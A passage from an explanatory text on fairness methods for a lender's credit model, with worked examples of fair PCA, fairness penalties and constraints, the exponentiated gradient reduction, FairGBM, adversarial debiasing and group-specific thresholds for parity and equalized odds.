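$$\mathrm{excess}_A = 4\sin^2\theta, \qquad \mathrm{excess}_B = \cos^2\theta$$

Ordinary PCA keeps income ($\theta = 0$), which has the larger variance overall, so group A loses nothing and group B loses everything. The larger of the two groups' errors is smallest when the errors are equal, at $\tan\theta = 1/2$. The fair direction is therefore about (0.89, 0.45), which gives both groups an error of 0.8.

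This exchange lowers B's error by only 0.2 and raises A's by 0.8, so the average error goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Other definitions of balance raise the average error even more in this example. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, consider two that use the variance each group keeps. One maximizes the smaller of the two amounts, and the other maximizes their product.

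| Criterion | Direction (income, credit history) | Error in A | Error in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smallest possible value of the larger excess error | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Largest product of kept variances | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Largest possible value of the smaller kept variance | (0.45, 0.89) | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The last criterion discards four fifths of A's variation because B has so little variation to keep. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025) reject it for this reason in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*. Papers use the name "fair PCA" for several of these criteria, so a lender should check which one a piece of software applies.

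The units also matter. If the lender measured credit history in months instead of years, the variance of that column would be 144 times as large. PCA would then keep credit history, and A would lose all its variance. Rescaling each column to the same overall variance, a routine precaution, creates a tie, because income has a variance of 2 in A and credit history has a variance of 2 in B. Small sampling differences then decide which column PCA keeps. Tantipongpipat and colleagues simulated a similar case, and the variance that PCA kept for each group varied widely from one sample to the next. In the rescaled example, the fair direction lies halfway between the axes and gives each group an error of 1. The average error under ordinary PCA is also 1, so equalizing the groups' errors does not raise the average.

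### Finding the fair direction

With more columns, the lender can't find the fair projection by turning a single angle. Samadi and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of the matrix $P = UU^\top$. If $C_g$ is group $g$'s covariance matrix and $s_g$ is the most variance that any $k$ dimensions could keep for that group, then

$$\mathrm{excess}_g = s_g - \mathrm{tr}(C_g P)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This formula is linear in $P$, which makes it easy to optimize. The difficulty is that $P$ must be a projection, and a mixture of two projections is usually not one. The method therefore relaxes this requirement and restores it later:

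1. Find the symmetric matrix $P$ that minimizes the larger excess error, allowing any $P$ whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most $k$. An eigenvalue between 0 and 1 means that $P$ keeps a direction only partly. Problems of this kind are called semidefinite programs, and standard software can solve them.
2. Fix the directions found in step 1 and optimize only how much of each to keep. This is a linear program. It has a solution in which at most two directions are kept partly and all others fully or not at all, so at most $k+1$ directions remain.
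3. If the solution keeps a share $\lambda$ of a direction's variance, multiply the data in that direction by $1-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. The squared error left behind is then exactly the share $1-\lambda$.

Samadi and colleagues proved that, for two groups, the projection that minimizes the larger excess error always gives both groups the same excess error. If one group's excess error were larger, turning the projection slightly could reduce it, so the original projection would not have been the best.

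In the lender's example, step 1 may return a matrix with 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both groups then have the correct error of 0.8, but the lender still has to store two numbers per applicant, so the number of dimensions has not fallen. That matrix is the average of two true projections, onto (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45), and each of them gives the same errors while storing only one number per applicant. Tantipongpipat and colleagues proved that, with two groups, every best solution that is not an average of others is a true projection onto $k$ dimensions, so the extra dimension in the 2018 title is unnecessary.

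With more groups, the excess errors can't always be equal, and the method may need more dimensions to match the best possible result. For $m$ groups, the 2018 analysis allowed up to $m-1$ extra dimensions. Tantipongpipat and colleagues reduced this to

$$\left\lfloor \sqrt{2m + \tfrac14} - \tfrac32 \right\rfloor$$

which is one for four groups and two for six. In their experiments on credit-card clients (four and six groups) and the Adult records (five racial groups), almost every solution needed none. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of groups is unlimited, even for a single dimension, so a method that is both exact and fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. Their proof concerns the criterion based on the smallest kept variance.

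### Faster solutions and nested components

In the worst case, doubling the number of columns makes a standard solver for semidefinite programs take about 90 times as long. Samadi and colleagues used an approximation that repeats ordinary PCA 10 to 20 times, changing the weights on the groups between runs.

Shen and colleagues found a more direct route for two groups. They showed that the fair projection comes from ordinary PCA on a weighted mixture of the two groups' covariance matrices,

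$$t\,C_A + (1-t)\,C_B$$

so the computer only has to search for one number, $t$. On the face data, their method took 7 to 9 seconds, compared with about 5 for ordinary PCA and 54 to 58 for the 2018 method. The two groups' excess errors agreed to within 0.001%. The overall reconstruction error was between 0.01% and 20.44% higher than under ordinary PCA, depending on the dataset and the number of dimensions. The approach extends to three groups but not, so far, to four or more.

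Weighting alone is not quite enough in the lender's example. The mixture has variances of $4t$ and $1-t$, so PCA keeps income when $t$ is above 0.2 and credit history when it is below. PCA can return the fair direction only when $t$ is exactly 0.2, where every direction has the same variance. Shen and colleagues handle such ties with an extra search among the tied directions, though they encountered none in their experiments.

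Changing the number of dimensions is harder with these methods than with ordinary PCA. A lender that has computed five ordinary components can switch to three by dropping the last two. But the best fair projection onto three dimensions may have little in common with the one onto five, so the lender would have to compute a new projection and convert all its records again. Matakos and colleagues instead choose one fair direction, remove it from the data and repeat, so that each smaller set of components is part of any larger one.

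Nesting generally conflicts with equal excess error. Once the groups share the first directions, the most that the next one can capture may differ between groups. Matakos and colleagues therefore compare each new direction with the best one still available to each group, and equalize the sum of these per-direction losses across groups. Their method does this exactly for two groups and approximately for more. It took 0.7 seconds to find eight components in a COMPAS dataset with 189 columns, compared with 143 seconds for the method by Tantipongpipat and colleagues.

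### When the first improvements are nearly free

A lender does not have to equalize the errors completely. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, minimize the average error plus a penalty on the worst-served group:

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{largest excess error}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary PCA, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the fully fair projection. They proved that, under stated conditions, a small $\lambda$ reduces the largest excess error by about $2\zeta\lambda$ and raises the average error by only about $\zeta\lambda^2$, where $\zeta$ depends on the data. Halving the reduction in the largest excess error therefore quarters the increase in average error, and the first small reductions barely raise it.

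Ordinary PCA minimizes the average error, so turning its direction by a small angle $\theta$ raises that error only in proportion to $\theta^2$. The worst-served group's error is not at its minimum, and it usually falls in proportion to $\theta$. A small enough turn therefore usually lowers that group's error by much more than it raises the average.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size and two features. In the first group, both features have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. In the second, the variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance is −1. The table shows results for this example, from ordinary PCA to a solution with equal errors for both groups.

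| Projection onto one dimension | Excess error, first group | Excess error, second group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.500 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 1.507 |
| Equal excess errors | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.537 |

The penalty of 0.1 reduces the first group's excess error by 13% and raises the average error by 0.4%. Making the errors equal reduces that excess by 31% and raises the average error by 2.5%.

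The result requires a clear difference in variance between the directions that PCA keeps and those it drops, and a correlation between the kept and dropped directions within the worst-served group. If several groups tie for worst, their correlations must not cancel out. The lender's income example fails the second condition. Income doesn't vary in group B, so it can't be correlated with credit history there, and B's error of $\cos^2\theta$ changes only in proportion to $\theta^2$ for small $\theta$. Each unit taken off B's error always adds 1.5 to the average, so ordinary PCA remains the best choice until the penalty reaches 1.5, when the solution jumps to the fair direction.

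Xu and colleagues also tested their method on a US health survey in which people wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. They described each person's average day by 288 five-minute readings, and reduced these to two numbers. They divided the 6,055 people into four age bands and weighted the bands equally. They fitted the projections on 80% of the people and measured the errors on the rest, using 30 random splits. Under ordinary PCA, people aged 6 to 17 were the worst-served group in 29 of the 30 splits.

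With a penalty of 0.1, the largest excess error fell by a median of 18.5% on the held-out people, and it fell in 29 of the 30 splits. The overall error rose by 0.053%. The table shows medians over the splits, with each change calculated within a split before the median was taken.

| Age | Excess error, ordinary PCA | Excess error, penalty of 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 | −54 |
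| 18–39 | 151 | 179 | +24 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 | +22 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 | +18 |

The two percentages make the exchange look better than it is, because they have different bases. Summarizing 288 readings with two numbers leaves out about 55% of their variation, so the overall error is large and even a noticeable loss is a tiny share of it. In the original units, the youngest group gained 54, while the other three groups all lost, by about 63 in total. That is still a reasonable exchange for someone who cares most about the worst-served group.

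Stronger penalties added little. A penalty of 0.2 reduced the largest excess error by 24.8% and raised the overall error by 0.15%. For a penalty of 0.4, the figures were 24.9% and 0.18%. Small samples also limit the gains. In simulations with 200 columns, a penalty of 0.5 reduced the largest excess error by 25.5% with 550 records and by 39.3% with three times as many.

### Equal reconstruction does not mean equal treatment

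Samadi and colleagues state that they do not aim to hide the sensitive attribute, and their method does not hide it. In the lender's income example, the fair projection leaves group A with a variance of 3.2 and group B with 0.2. If the features are normally distributed, a rule that assigns everyone within 0.77 of the average to B, and everyone else to A, correctly identifies 91% of B and 67% of A. A lender accepting everyone at least 1 unit above the average would accept 29% of A and 1% of B. With ordinary PCA, the same cut-off would accept 31% of A and nobody from B, so equalizing the errors barely changes the demographic parity gap.

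How the user centres the data can also affect how much the projection reveals. Samadi and colleagues measure all records from the overall average, so a difference between the groups' averages counts as variation worth keeping. Xu and colleagues, like Matakos and colleagues, measure each record from its own group's average, which removes such differences. In the earlier example, the two groups' average incomes differ by 2 units, and the variances within each group are 1 for income and 1.5 for credit history. Centring on the overall average keeps income, which reveals the group, while centring each group separately keeps credit history, which does not. This protection is accidental, since both versions would keep income if its variance within each group were 2.

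Better reconstruction can still improve decisions. Suppose, in the worked example, the people in A who repay are those with above-average incomes, and the people in B who repay are those with longer than average credit histories. Ordinary PCA keeps only income, which is the same for everyone in B, so a model has to accept all of B or none. The rule "accept everyone above the average" makes no mistakes in either group when it is applied along the fair direction (0.89, 0.45).

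The direction (0.89, −0.45) has the same reconstruction errors, so the method's criterion does not favour either direction. Along this one, all of B's repayers fall below the average, so any rule that accepts people above a cut-off at or above the average would reject them all. Reconstruction error also doesn't reflect how small a change would have made perfect decisions possible. Turning the income axis one degree towards credit history would have been enough, even though B's excess error would still be almost 1.

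The experiments by Samadi, Tantipongpipat, Shen, Matakos, Xu and their colleagues measure reconstruction, and in some cases running time, but not the predictions of a model trained on the reduced data. They show that ordinary PCA describes some groups worse than others and that fair PCA can correct this, but not whether either method changes who gets a loan. Xu and colleagues state that their criterion does not cover fairness in later decisions. A lender could test the effect on loan decisions by training the same model on each projection and comparing the true positive rates in each group.

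Researchers often use PCA to explore or plot their data before anyone makes a decision with them, and for these uses reconstruction is what matters. Samadi and colleagues argue that a summary that describes men better than women, or white people better than minorities, may be unacceptable in itself. They draw on Kate Crawford's distinction between harm in how people are represented and harm in what they receive.

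## Changing the training procedure

Pre-processing affects decisions only through a model later trained on the changed data. In-processing makes fairness part of training. Its three main techniques are a penalty for unfairness in the training objective, an explicit limit on unfairness, and an *adversary*, a second model that predicts people's group from the first model's output.

### A penalty for unfairness

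Training normally looks for the model with the smallest *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A penalty adds a second term:

$$\min_f\; \mathrm{loss}(f) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{unfairness}(f)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra loss the lender will accept to remove one unit of unfairness.

Many training methods improve a model in small steps, so they need an objective that responds to small changes. Acceptance rates don't, because a small change in a score usually changes no decision. Fairness penalties therefore tend to use the scores. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts these penalties into three families: those that compare statistics of the two groups' predictions, such as their average scores; those that compare the internal numbers a neural network computes for each group; and those that measure the statistical dependence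 between prediction and group.

Comparing average scores is the simplest option, but the Bank data showed that groups with nearly equal averages can still have an acceptance gap of more than 10 points. Liu and colleagues propose a penalty that compares the whole distributions of scores and is zero only if they are identical.

### Why the weight is hard to set

Suppose the lender minimizes its error rate plus $\lambda$ times the acceptance gap. Its current rule makes 226 errors in 1,000 decisions and has a gap of 31 percentage points, so the objective starts at $0.226 + 0.31\lambda$.

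The cheapest way to narrow the gap is to accept some of the 312 low-scored applicants in B, of whom 60 repaid and 252 defaulted. Accepting one of them at random costs, in expected accuracy,

$$\frac{252-60}{312}\times\frac{1}{1000} \approx 0.00062$$

and closes the gap by $1/400 = 0.0025$. The exchange is worthwhile if $0.0025\lambda$ exceeds 0.00062, which happens once $\lambda$ passes about 0.25 (more exactly, 0.246).

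The lender can't tell these 312 people apart, so the same calculation applies to each one it accepts until the gap closes after 124. The best rule therefore changes abruptly as $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 0.24$ the lender changes nothing and keeps its 31-point gap. At $\lambda = 0.25$ it goes all the way to parity, and accuracy falls from 77.4% to 69.8%. A lender that wanted a gap of 10 points couldn't get one by adjusting the weight.

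Finer scores make the jump smaller. If a better score showed that 25 of the most promising 62 people would repay, and 13 of the next 62, any weight between about 0.08 and 0.23 would halve the gap. No weight would produce a gap of 10 points, but with many such small steps, most target gaps would have a matching weight. The lender would still have to find that weight by training one model after another, because a weight such as 0.15 doesn't indicate what gap it will produce.

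### Stating the limit instead

A constraint names the result directly:

$$\min_f\; \mathrm{loss}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{gap}(f) \le 0.10$$

In the example, the lender would accept 84 of the 312 at random, which would give an accuracy of 72.2%. A constraint can also set a minimum on a ratio. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, describes one in which the ratio is the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's. Under the 80 percent rule, the minimum would be 0.8.

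Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that any requirement a model really must meet should take this form. The simplest method they recommend looks much like a penalty, except that the weight, now called a *multiplier*, changes during training:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{gap}_t - 0.10)\big)$$

The multiplier rises when the gap is above the allowed limit and falls when it is below. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes.

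They compared the two approaches on a task in which a model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 hit the target. Those runs had an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came nearest the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, so the experiment is evidence about how much tuning penalties need, not about what they can achieve. Updating the multiplier made each training run about 5% slower in this task and under 2% slower in another.

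Constraints are harder to enforce in neural networks. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the available algorithms and found none with guarantees for the general case, in which the objective and the constraints are both irregular and both estimated from samples. Their own constraints limit the difference between the groups' average losses, because losses change more smoothly than acceptance rates. A lender that used these constraints would still have to check its acceptance rates.

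### The exponentiated gradient reduction

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to enforce a constraint with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records. Their method reduces the problem to a series of ordinary training runs, and they analyse it as a game. One player picks a model to make the total cost small, and the other sets the multipliers to make violations expensive. For demographic parity it works as follows:

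1. Choose how far each group's acceptance rate may lie from the overall rate. Each group gets two constraints, one for being too high and one for being too low, and all multipliers start out equal. Opposite constraints then cancel, so the first model is the ordinary one.
2. Convert the multipliers into costs for accepting members of each group, and train a model on the records with those costs.
3. Measure by how much the model violates each constraint $k$, add $\eta$ times this amount to a running total $\theta_k$, and set the new multipliers to

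$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The exponential makes multipliers grow quickly on constraints that the models keep violating, and $B$ caps their sum.
5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by departing from its average choice so far. The result is the whole collection of models, and each new decision uses one of them picked at random.

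With two groups, the multipliers reduce to a single number $\lambda$. A wrong decision has a loss of 1. Accepting someone from A adds $\lambda/0.6$ to the loss, and accepting someone from B subtracts $\lambda/0.4$, where 0.6 and 0.4 are the groups' shares of applicants. A record's weight is the difference in loss between accepting and refusing that person.

| | Weight at λ = 0.2 | Weight at λ = 0.3 |
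|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A, defaulted | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| B, repaid | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B, defaulted | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, refusing all the low-scored applicants in B costs 60 × 1.5 = 90 and accepting them costs 252 × 0.5 = 126, so the trained model refuses them. At 0.3 the figures are 105 and 63, and it accepts all 312. (Above 0.4, accepting a defaulter from B becomes cheaper than refusing one, so the method relabels these records as well as reweighting them.)

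Accepting everyone in B overshoots, since B's acceptance rate becomes 100% while A's is 53%. The multiplier then falls, the next model rejects the low scorers again, and training alternates between the two rules. The solution is the average over rounds, which applies each rule to a share of the decisions. Using the generous rule for 40% of decisions and the original rule for the rest gives parity, while using it for 27% gives a 10-point gap at 72.2% accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a similar result for equalized odds, with accuracy and unfairness both measured in units of information. In that setting, mixing at most two fixed rules is enough to reach any point on the best trade-off curve, or come arbitrarily close to it.

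The mixture can give two identical applicants different answers. The method also returns only yes or no, so a lender can't later move the threshold or rank applicants to fill a fixed number of loans. The limit in step 1 is easy to misread because it applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on these methods, warns that the gap between two groups can be twice as large. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, the lender would need to enter 5.

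Agarwal and colleagues offer a *grid search* for users who want a single model. It trains one model for each of several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the best. The jump returns in the lender's case, because every model in the grid would have either the original gap or the reversed gap of 47 points. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data generated with privacy protection, found grid search unreliable, while the exponentiated gradient method produced modest but consistent improvements.

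### FairGBM

Lenders often use gradient boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The exponentiated gradient method trains a complete boosted model in every round. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022), which was developed for gradient boosting, updates the multipliers after each tree and so trains only one boosted model. It fits the next tree using a smooth stand-in for each group's error rate but adjusts the multipliers using the real rates, so they still respond to the actual violation if the stand-in is inaccurate.

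On 1.6 million US census records, FairGBM scored 99.3% on a scale where 100% means equal false negative rates for men and women. Ordinary boosting scored 74.6% at about the same accuracy. FairGBM took about twice as long to train as ordinary boosting, while the exponentiated gradient method took 22 times as long.

### Training against an adversary

The third technique leaves the measurement of unfairness to a model. In the version by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, the adversary receives the predictor's output and learns to predict the group, while the predictor's own weights $W$ change in each step by a small multiple of

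$$-\big(\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A\big)$$

Here $L_P$ is the predictor's loss and $L_A$ is the adversary's. The first term is the ordinary training step. The second removes the part of that step along the adversary's gradient, because that part could make the group easier to predict. The third increases the adversary's loss, with $\alpha$ controlling how strongly.

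The fairness criterion depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces demographic parity, and one that also receives the true outcome enforces equalized odds. Training the adversary only on borrowers who repaid gives equal opportunity.

Suppose an adversary predicts each applicant's group from the lender's decisions alone. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each person's true group. If 60% of applicants belong to A, the lowest possible loss without the decisions is 0.673. Using the decisions lowers it to 0.623. Raising it back to 0.673 requires training the predictor to accept applicants from each group at the same rate.

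Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income records, aiming for equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal. The model correctly identified 327 of 590 high-earning women, up from 325, and 1,840 of 3,256 high-earning men, down from 2,062. The true positive rates converged almost entirely because the model identified fewer high-earning men, so if a high prediction meant a loan, creditworthy women would have gained almost nothing.

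Adversaries are also hard to train. Zhang and colleagues call the process "touchy", and they had to raise $\alpha$ and shrink the predictor's steps over time to get equalized odds instead of something closer to demographic parity. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 45,079 training runs, found that users could generally control the trade-off between fairness and accuracy through the weight on the fairness term, except with adversarial debiasing.

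It is hard to tell whether an adversary is working, because a loss at chance level may mean that the predictor is hiding the group or that the adversary has learned nothing. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined this in models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. At full strength, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 of chance. At a tenth of that strength, the adversary learned to predict the group in one type of model, with a loss of 0.666 against 0.692 for chance, but learned nothing in another. For that second type, a loss at chance level is weak evidence that the group is hidden. When outcomes and groups fall into a limited number of categories, Xu avoids the problem by estimating the dependence between prediction and group directly from the data and penalizing it.

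### What the lender gains, and what it needs

The main argument for in-processing is that it pursues accuracy and fairness together, so it can look for the way to reduce a gap that loses the least accuracy. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that two in-processing methods tended to give better trade-offs than the pre-processing method it proposes, and attributes this to their direct control over the decision boundary.

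Another advantage is that many versions need the group label only during training. But deciding without the label can reduce accuracy more than one might expect. Suppose the lender's model uses only whether a score is high or low, and accepts a share $p$ of high scorers and a share $q$ of low scorers. The gap is then $0.31(p-q)$, which is zero only if $p = q$, so the model has to ignore the score. The most accurate rule with $p = q$ refuses everyone and is right 52% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a rule that can use the group label.

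Real models have more features, and some are proxies for group membership. A model trained for parity without the group label can use these proxies to favour applicants who resemble members of B. This solves the problem only to the extent that the proxies are accurate, and withholding the label doesn't stop the model from treating people differently by group. There is less published evidence about this situation than one might expect. Agarwal and colleagues count doing without the label as an advantage of their method, but they included the label as a feature in their experiments so that all methods had the same information.

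The lender must also be able to change the training code, or at least rerun the training with new weights. It must retrain for each new criterion and each new outcome to predict. Shi and colleagues point out that guarantees obtained in training may not carry over to other uses, as with a projection learned jointly with the predictor. The exponentiated gradient method was built for yes-or-no outcomes and usually enforces one criterion at a time, although *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to outcomes with several classes. In the worst case, halving the tolerance in step 5 quadruples the number of training rounds.

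### Fair in training, less fair afterwards

A constraint that holds for the training records may be violated more on new applicants. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this extra violation shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The smallest group matters most for demographic parity, while for equalized odds it is the smallest combination of group and outcome, which for the lender is the 120 repayers in B.

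Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the problem on the COMPAS records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained neural networks with and without fairness penalties and compared the parity gap on training data with the gap on test data. The gap was larger on test data for every method, especially with few records. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the two gaps, but others increased it, in some cases to twice the difference under ordinary training.

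Neural networks learn from small batches of records. As a simple remedy, Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of each batch from each gender. The table gives the gap on test data, in percentage points, for three penalties. The first compares average scores, and the other two measure dependence between prediction and group.

| Penalty | 250 records | 2,500 records | 250 records, balanced batches | 2,500 records, balanced batches |
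|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

In the first row, more data halves the gap, which suggests overfitting. Without balanced batches, more data barely narrows the gap for HSIC and doesn't narrow it at all for Prejudice Remover, so those penalties probably left much of the gap in place during training. Balancing helped the first two greatly, presumably because a batch with few women gives a poor estimate of the gap the penalty is meant to reduce. It did little for Prejudice Remover, despite the paper's statement that balancing consistently cuts the gap by an order of magnitude.

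*FIFA* (2022) combines the exponentiated gradient method with a training approach for imbalanced data, and reports that fairness then carries over better to new data.

The problem can be small when there are enough records. The FairGBM models scored 99.5% on the records that Cruz and colleagues used to select them and 99.3% on the separate census test data. The exponentiated gradient models scored 94.4% and 93.8%. Those datasets had hundreds of thousands of people in each group. A lender with 120 repayers in its smaller group has a sample much closer in size to those in the COMPAS experiments, so a model that met a limit in training is likely to exceed it on new applications.

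## Adjusting a trained model's decisions

Post-processing changes how the lender uses the trained model's scores without changing the model. In the lending example, the lender can work out the adjustment from just the eight counts of repayers and defaulters. The same score can then lead to different decisions in groups A and B, so the lender usually has to know a new applicant's group.

### A threshold for each group

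A lender that wants the fewest errors accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. To narrow an acceptance gap, it can raise that threshold for A and lower it for B. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, worked out how far to move each threshold so as to lose the least accuracy. With 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B, the thresholds are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac12 + \frac{t}{2\times 0.6}, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12 - \frac{t}{2\times 0.4}$$

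and the lender increases $t$ from zero until the gap is small enough. The smaller group's threshold moves further because one extra acceptance in B closes the gap by 1/400, while one extra refusal in A closes it by only 1/600.

The chance of repaying, estimated from the example's records, is 84.9% for high scorers in A, 31.9% for low scorers in A, 68.2% for high scorers in B and 19.2% for low scorers in B. No decision changes until $t$ reaches 0.246, the same value at which a penalty in the training objective began to have an effect. The thresholds are then 70.5% for A and 19.2% for B, so the estimate for B's 312 low scorers exactly equals their threshold. Accepting all of them would overshoot parity, so the lender accepts 124 at random. A large enough penalty produced the same rule, with the same accuracy of 69.8%. Refusing 186 of A's high scorers would also achieve parity, but with an accuracy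 of 64.4%.

With finer scores, almost no applicants score exactly at a threshold, so the lender doesn't need the random draw. Zeng and colleagues also point out that a lender can try different limits on the gap without retraining, since only the thresholds change. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities within each group. If the model overestimates how often B's applicants repay, the thresholds will be wrong.

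### Reject-option classification

Reject-option classification also amounts to a separate threshold for each group, but it starts from a theory about how past decisions went wrong. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, suppose that a decision maker first judges an applicant's merit fairly, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount depending on the applicant's group. This bias changes the decision only in close cases, so the method overrides the model's answer for everyone whose predicted probability is within some margin $\eta$ of 50%. Within that band, it accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else.

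The method sets a threshold of 50% minus $\eta$ for one group and 50% plus $\eta$ for the other. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes it this way, with thresholds that achieve parity while staying as close to 50% as possible. Moving both thresholds by the same amount ignores group sizes, so it usually loses more accuracy than the unequal shifts that Zeng and colleagues derived.

In the lending example, the method can't achieve parity. A margin below 30.8 points changes no decisions. Between 30.8 and 34.9 points, the method accepts everyone in B, which turns the 31-point gap into a 47-point gap in B's favour. Above 34.9 points, it also refuses everyone in A.

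The theory suits some labels better than others. Kamiran and colleagues use the example of university admissions, where the label records a committee's decision and prejudice could well decide a close case. Whether a borrower repays is mostly not the lender's decision, and a model may be unsure about a borrower because the features contain little relevant information.

Kamiran and colleagues offer other ways to find suspect cases. One is to set aside applicants on whom several models disagree. Another uses situation testing, a legal procedure that compares a case with similar ones. They worry about reverse discrimination, in which the method favours someone without a legitimate reason. If women apply more often to competitive programmes, for instance, part of the gap in admission rates between men and women reflects their choice of programme. The researchers therefore measure separately the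 part of a gap that such factors cannot explain.

### Deriving equalized odds from the ROC curves

Equalized odds constrains two rates per group, rather than the one that demographic parity constrains, and a single threshold for each group usually can't match both rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues solved this problem geometrically. For each threshold, they plotted a group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls, the points trace the group's *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") from (0, 0), where the lender accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. A higher curve means the score predicts better in that group.

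Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for both groups, which means a point at the same height on each group's ROC curve. If the score is fine-grained, a fixed threshold for each group can always achieve this. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but the curves may meet only at their two ends, where everyone gets the same decision regardless of score.

Randomizing makes more points available. If a lender applies one threshold to a random share of a group and another to the rest, the group's rates lie on the straight line between the two points. Each group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and its ROC curve, as well as points above the curve where a straight line bridges a dip. The lender needs a point that both groups can reach, so its best options lie along whichever group's upper edge is lower. The lender chooses the least costly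 of these points and gives each group the one or two thresholds that produce it. People above both thresholds always get a loan, people below both never do, and those in between are approved at random.

Because the lender's score has only two values, each upper edge has a single corner. A's is at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 75%, and B's is at 10% and 50%. Neither group can reach the other's corner. The edges cross where A's line from (0, 0) meets B's line towards (1, 1). If $x$ is the false positive rate there, then

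$$3.75\,x = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{0.9}\,(x - 0.1)$$

which gives $x = 13.9\%$ and a true positive rate of 52.2%. This is also the most accurate point. With 480 repayers and 520 defaulters, a higher false positive rate pays off only if each extra point brings at least 1.08 points of true positive rate. Below the crossing it brings 3.75, and above it only 0.56.

To reach this point, the lender accepts 69.6% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and 4.3% of B's low scorers. Its accuracy is 69.8%.

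For equal opportunity, the lender must equalize the true positive rates, which are 75% for A and 50% for B. It can raise B's rate to 75% by accepting half of B's low scorers at random, which lowers accuracy to 67.8%. Lowering A's rate to 50% by accepting only two thirds of A's high scorers gives an accuracy of 70.0%, so the most accurate solution leaves the decisions for B unchanged.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Accuracy |
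|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 318 | 88 | 75%, 50% | 20%, 10% | 77.4% |
| Demographic parity | 318 | 212 | 75%, 70% | 20%, 46% | 69.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 212 | 88 | 50%, 50% | 13%, 10% | 70.0% |
| Equalized odds | 221 | 102 | 52%, 52% | 14%, 14% | 69.8% |

The three corrected rules are almost equally accurate, but the lender makes 530 loans under demographic parity, 300 under equal opportunity and 323 under equalized odds.

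Hardt and colleagues also proved that two very different situations can produce exactly the same data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only by revealing the group. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which does determine repayment but differs between groups. The correction for equalized odds removes a proxy in the first case, but in the second it treats equally wealthy people differently according to their group. The lender can't tell from the data that post-processing uses which of these the correction is doing.

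### Lotteries and missing labels

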